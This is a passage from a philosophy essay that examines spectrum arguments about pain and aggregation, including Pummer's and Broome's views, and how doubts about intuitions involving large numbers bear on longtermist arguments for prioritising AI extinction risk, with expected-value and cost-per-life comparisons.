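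None of these surveys measured how people's confidence changed as the numbers rose, so they do not test premise (9) directly. The nearest evidence Voorhoeve mentions is a set of experiments by Schumacher and colleagues, in which one person's gain came at a small cost to each of several others. When the gain was large relative to the cost, many participants ignored how many people bore the cost. The number never went above 32, well within the range Pummer thinks we can imagine. These participants showed the steadiness he describes, but either explanation could account for it.

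### Smaller numbers and extreme trade-offs

Pummer set aside Greene's smaller case, which compares one excellent life with 1,001 drab ones, because one excellent life is no substitute for ten billion. His reply becomes harder to defend if we replace the ten billion excellent lives one at a time, each with 1,001 drab ones. If the first replacement is an improvement, and its value doesn't depend on who else exists, then every other replacement is an improvement too, and we end up with about ten trillion drab lives and no excellent ones.

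Elsewhere in his dissertation, Pummer calls it implausible that the value of bringing people into existence could depend on how many others already exist. That makes it hard for him to say that the replacements stop being improvements once enough excellent lives have been replaced. He could more safely reject the first replacement, since he never says that 1,001 drab lives would outweigh one excellent life.

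The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has proposed that extreme trade-offs, rather than large numbers as such, mislead us. Reducing the number of hangnail pains might not remove this problem, because the gap in intensity between torture and a sore finger is the same at four years as at a billion. Pummer assumes that our intuitions are reliable except about large numbers, so his argument does not rule this problem out.

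But a wide gap in intensity cannot by itself discredit a judgement. Two years of torture are worse than one minute of hangnail pain, and the size of the difference is no reason to doubt that. A trade-off seems likely to mislead us only when we have to weigh a huge difference in number against a huge difference in intensity. The difference in number is small when four people each have a sore finger for a year, but much larger when 50,000 do. Gustafsson's proposal would therefore leave Pummer with his easiest cases and cast doubt on the larger ones, which he needs most if the break-even point is far away.

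## What follows for adding up harms and for the priority given to AI risk?

In 2013 Pummer left open how much the intuition against Hangnails for Torture should count against the arguments for it. The main argument, known as a spectrum argument, uses the kind of small trade-offs that led him to tentatively reject the intuition in his dissertation. In *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* (2017), he examined a version about how long a pain lasts rather than how many people feel it, but he thinks his main claims apply to both.

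### The pain spectrum argument

The argument has three premises:

- **Finite Spectrum:** a finite series of pain intensities runs from torture down to a mild hangnail, each just noticeably milder than the one before.
- **Tradeoffs:** for a pain of any intensity and length, some much longer pain that is slightly milder would be worse.
- **Transitivity:** if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

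By Tradeoffs, some longer period of slightly milder agony is worse than two years of torture, some still longer period of slightly milder pain is worse than that, and so on down to hangnail pain. By Transitivity, some number of years of hangnail pain is therefore worse than two years of torture.

The durations grow quickly. Suppose there are 100 intensities and doubling the duration is enough at each step. The hangnail pain would then last about 10^30 years. If the duration had to grow tenfold at each step instead, the pain would last 2 × 10^99 years.

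The philosopher Larry Temkin finds the first two premises compelling, along with the claim that no amount of hangnail pain is worse than the torture. He concludes that there is strong reason to reject Transitivity. But he also sees strong reason to keep it, because so much of our reasoning depends on it, and he does not commit to either view.

Pummer replies that rejecting Transitivity wouldn't solve the problem. We can compare every pain with the same two years of torture instead of with the pain before it. Three years of torture are clearly worse than two. Suppose that whenever some duration at one intensity is worse than the two years of torture, some longer duration at the next intensity down is also worse than those two years. It follows, without Transitivity, that some duration of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture. Pummer thinks anyone who accepts Tradeoffs should accept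 this assumption too. If extra duration can make up for a slight drop in intensity when we compare two pains directly, it should also do so when we compare each of them with a third.

A critic could say that this link seems plausible only because we already believe in Transitivity. Pummer answers that Transitivity entails the link but not the reverse, and that the link's appeal is more like the appeal of treating like cases alike. Someone who thinks an outcome's value depends on what we compare it with may not feel that appeal. Pummer concludes only that the spectrum argument gives at most weak reason to reject Transitivity.

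### The cost of rejecting a trade-off

Anyone who accepts Transitivity but rejects Hangnails for Torture will probably have to reject Tradeoffs. Pummer considers two ways to do this. One is to say that extra duration matters less and less, so that the badness of a pain approaches a ceiling as it lasts longer. He tests this with two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads means immediate death and tails means a very long period of pain followed by death. In the second, heads means a candy bar and then death, and tails means a vastly longer period of the same pain. If badness has a ceiling and the pain in the first gamble is long enough, the extra years in the second add so little badness that the candy bar makes the second gamble better. Pummer finds this very hard to believe.

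The other way is to say that a slight difference in intensity can outweigh any difference in duration. Pummer calls a view hypersensitive when it lets a slight difference of one kind make a radical difference of another kind. He compares this to someone deserving hell rather than heaven because of one extra mild obscenity.

Pummer returns to the problem in *Sorites on What Matters* (2022), where he answers people who think that a spectrum argument is just another sorites. In a sorites argument, we remove grains from a heap of sand one at a time and conclude that a single grain is still a heap. Pummer thinks we can easily draw an arbitrary line between "heap" and "not a heap", because both can describe the same pile. An arbitrary line between "better" and "not better" is much harder to accept, because these are not two descriptions of the same fact.

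Parfit's milk bottle example suggests an objection to the charge of hypersensitivity. If everyone in a huge population becomes slightly worse off, the total loss may be enormous, so it would be unsurprising if extra lives could not make up for it. Pummer accepts this and imagines lowering people's well-being one person at a time, adding any number of people at the lower level after each change. If each step can be an improvement, then by Transitivity the whole sequence is too. Someone who denies that must say that at some point one person's slight loss outweighs any number of extra good lives.

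### Is the argument valid?

In his 2025 article, Broome argues that some well-known spectrum arguments, including one of Temkin's and one of Parfit's, are invalid because they rest on the mistaken assumption that a series of ever-lower levels must eventually reach the bottom. Suppose torture has intensity 100 and a hangnail has intensity 1. The series 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on halves the distance to 50 each time, so it goes down for ever without reaching 50, let alone 1.

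A ranking of pains could work like this. Suppose a pain of intensity i is worse than two years of torture only if it lasts more than 100 / (i − 50) years:

| Intensity | Years needed to be worse than the torture |
|---|---|
| 75 | more than 4 |
| 60 | more than 10 |
| 51 | more than 100 |
| 50.1 | more than 1,000 |
| 50 or less | no number is enough |

For any pain with an intensity above 50, extra duration can make up for a small enough drop in intensity, yet no amount of hangnail pain is worse than the torture. Such a ranking need not be vague or contain a sudden jump.

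Pummer's version of the argument is valid because he fixes the size of a slight drop in advance and assumes that extra duration can always make up for a drop of that size. In the example, a drop from 50.5 to 49.5 would violate this assumption. Broome doubts that intuition can support this premise. It is easy to confuse "for every case, there is a small enough drop" with "there is a small drop that works in every case", and he thinks our intuitions may support only the first, weaker claim. He adds that in population cases many people reject even the weaker claim, because they think adding people is neutral. That reason doesn't apply to pain, since hardly anyone is neutral about a longer period of agony.

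Broome says we should feel "no discomfort" about giving up the stronger premise once we see that a ranking can have such a limit. The ranking is consistent, as he says, but this doesn't answer Pummer's complaint. Pummer's one-person-at-a-time argument still applies if we keep Transitivity and extend a population ranking of this kind to groups whose members have different levels of well-being.

Large-number scepticism does not settle the matter either. The late steps of the spectrum argument compare durations that nobody can picture, so sceptics who distrust our intuitions about the conclusion should distrust our intuitions about those steps too. They could test Tradeoffs on pains lasting a day, a month and a year, and project the result onto longer ones. But that is Pummer's own 2013 method, and it would support both Tradeoffs and the denial of Hangnails for Torture, so we would still have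 to decide which to give up. Pummer concludes that ways of avoiding such conclusions are "far more implausible than most of us would like to believe".

### The size of the future and AI risk

Doubts about moral intuitions involving large numbers also bear on a prominent argument for giving priority to AI risk, the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Pummer's 2013 article does not itself discuss AI or the long-term future.

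In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that the best thing society can do with its resources is usually whatever most improves the far future. Their main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10^24. Their most cautious is 10^14, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that there are no conscious digital beings. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century at 0.1% or more, and assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. On these figures, each $100 of this spending does as much good as saving a trillion lives on the main estimate, or 100 lives on the cautious one. By comparison, $100 spent on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 lives in the near future.

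A simpler example shows the structure of the argument. Suppose there will be 10^15 future people if humanity survives this century, and some project cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. The expected gain is

10^15 × 1/1,000,000 = 10^9 lives.

This is a billion expected lives, compared with about 8,000 if we count only the eight billion people alive today.

Nobody can picture 10^15 people, but part of this calculation doesn't require us to. If each good life makes the world better, we can infer from that principle alone that 10^15 good lives are better than 10^9 lives of the same quality. But the principle is disputed. Broome quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's remark that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". Broome also points out that economists who put a value on road safety count the lives saved, but not the children the survivors go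 on to have. If new lives are neutral, most of the billion expected lives don't count in the calculation.

Greaves and MacAskill think AI risk is less exposed to this objection than other extinction risks. An AI system that took power, or a dictator who used one to stay in power, might rule over a vast population for millions of years. Preventing that would improve future lives rather than determine whether they exist, and most theories count such an improvement as good.

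### Tiny chances and tiny claims

The project in the example has only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, so it almost certainly makes no difference. Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good can always be better than a certain, modest good. For example, a two-in-a-trillion chance of securing 10^15 lives is worth 2,000 expected lives, so someone who maximises expected lives must prefer it to saving 1,000 people for certain. This seems absurd to many people. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on a controversial assumption about very small probabilities.

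Large-number scepticism would weaken this objection. If 10^15 lives feel much like a billion, we may be rejecting the gamble because we fail to grasp how much is at stake. A defender of the intuition could copy Pummer and test smaller numbers, such as a two-in-a-trillion chance of saving a million people, then ten million, then a hundred million. Many people would no doubt still be sure that saving 1,000 for certain is better. But someone who maximises expected lives saved would agree with them in all these cases, since the gamble becomes better only above 500 trillion lives. As with the hangnails, confidence about these smaller cases is therefore weak evidence about cases above that threshold.

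Aggregation raises a separate difficulty. The project gives each of the 10^15 future people only a one-in-a-million better chance of a good life. Suppose the same money could save someone from certain death today. If we compare people one to one, as Voorhoeve suggests many of us do, each future person's claim looks trivial beside the claim of the person facing death, and we might refuse to add the trivial claims together. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites Emma Curran among those who use concerns about aggregation to challenge the case for reducing such risks.

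This comparison resembles Hangnails for Torture, so a large-number sceptic would distrust the intuition behind it, and Pummer's argument might lend some support to that intuition. But each future person could lose an entire life, which is a far greater loss than a hangnail pain. Their claims are small only if we discount them by the probability that our help will make a difference. If we consider what happens to people when a project succeeds, their claims are as strong as anyone's, provided that people who might never exist can have claims at all.

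### Rejecting the total view may not be enough

Rejecting the total view, perhaps because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, may not avoid the argument. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average rather than total well-being. But Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that when enough other beings exist whatever we do, it and many similar views rank outcomes much as a theory that adds up lives would. Any group we can affect then changes the overall average only slightly, and by an amount nearly proportional to the group's size.

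In their example, we can raise the average well-being of ten billion present people from 1 to 1.5, or increase the chance that 10^17 future people will exist with a well-being of 2. The chance of survival starts at 50%, and the unaffected beings have an average well-being of zero. The table gives the increase in that chance at which the two options are equally good.

| Theory | Unaffected beings | Increase needed |
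|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | none | 1 in 4 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^13 | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^20 | about 1 in 40 million |
| Adding up lives | any number | 1 in 40 million |

Tarsney and Thomas's figure of 10^13 is a cautious estimate of the number of mammals that have already lived, reduced to allow for short lives and small brains. The figure of 10^20 assumes a thousand other civilisations as large as ours could become, which is pure speculation. Even the smaller figure makes survival much more important to an average utilitarian, but it makes no difference to someone who thinks that adding good lives is neutral.

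### How many future lives are at stake?

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that we should add up future lives, and objects to the estimates instead. He argues that longtermists often overlook the risks that humanity would face after surviving this century. Humanity would have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years only if the risk of extinction stayed below about two in a million per century, and many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%.

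To apply his model to the example above, suppose the 10^15 people are spread over 100,000 centuries, with ten billion in each, and the project reduces only this century's risk.

| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected lives if we survive this century | Gain from a one-in-a-million cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^15 | 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 10^13 | 10 million |
| 1% | 10^12 | 1 million |
| 20% | 5 × 10^10 | 50,000 |

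Thorstad adds that populations may shrink. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. A one-in-a-million cut would then be worth at most 20,000 to 30,000 lives. The figure of a billion in the original calculation therefore depends far more on assumptions about later risks and birth rates than on people's ability to imagine large numbers.

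The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that we should give some probability to a future in which extinction risk falls almost to zero, perhaps because advanced AI removes it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a state is possible, and a 10% chance that we would reach it after escaping the present danger. The value of reducing risk then falls by a factor of only 100. In the example, this would leave ten million expected lives from that possibility alone. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, differs from dangers that recur every century, because the danger ends if we survive its arrival or if it turns out to be impossible.

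This is a good reply to anyone who treats a constant risk of 20% per century as certain. But Bentham's Bulldog also relies on the possibility of 10^52 future people and on some chance of infinitely many. The more the expected value comes from such remote possibilities, the more the argument depends on fanaticism.

The case for reducing AI risk need not depend on any of this. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions imply that $1 billion would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, and suppose that the catastrophe would kill them all, that equals saving 80,000 lives at $12,500 each. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so they would be the better choice. But Greaves and MacAskill also cite a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5%. If $1 billion could still prevent one in a hundred catastrophes,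 the cost would fall to $250 a life. These figures are generous to AI safety, since many people alive today will die of other causes before the century ends, and the estimate of what $1 billion can achieve is a guess from 2021. Still, the comparison with bednets depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much the money would reduce that risk, not on intuitions about 10^15 people.
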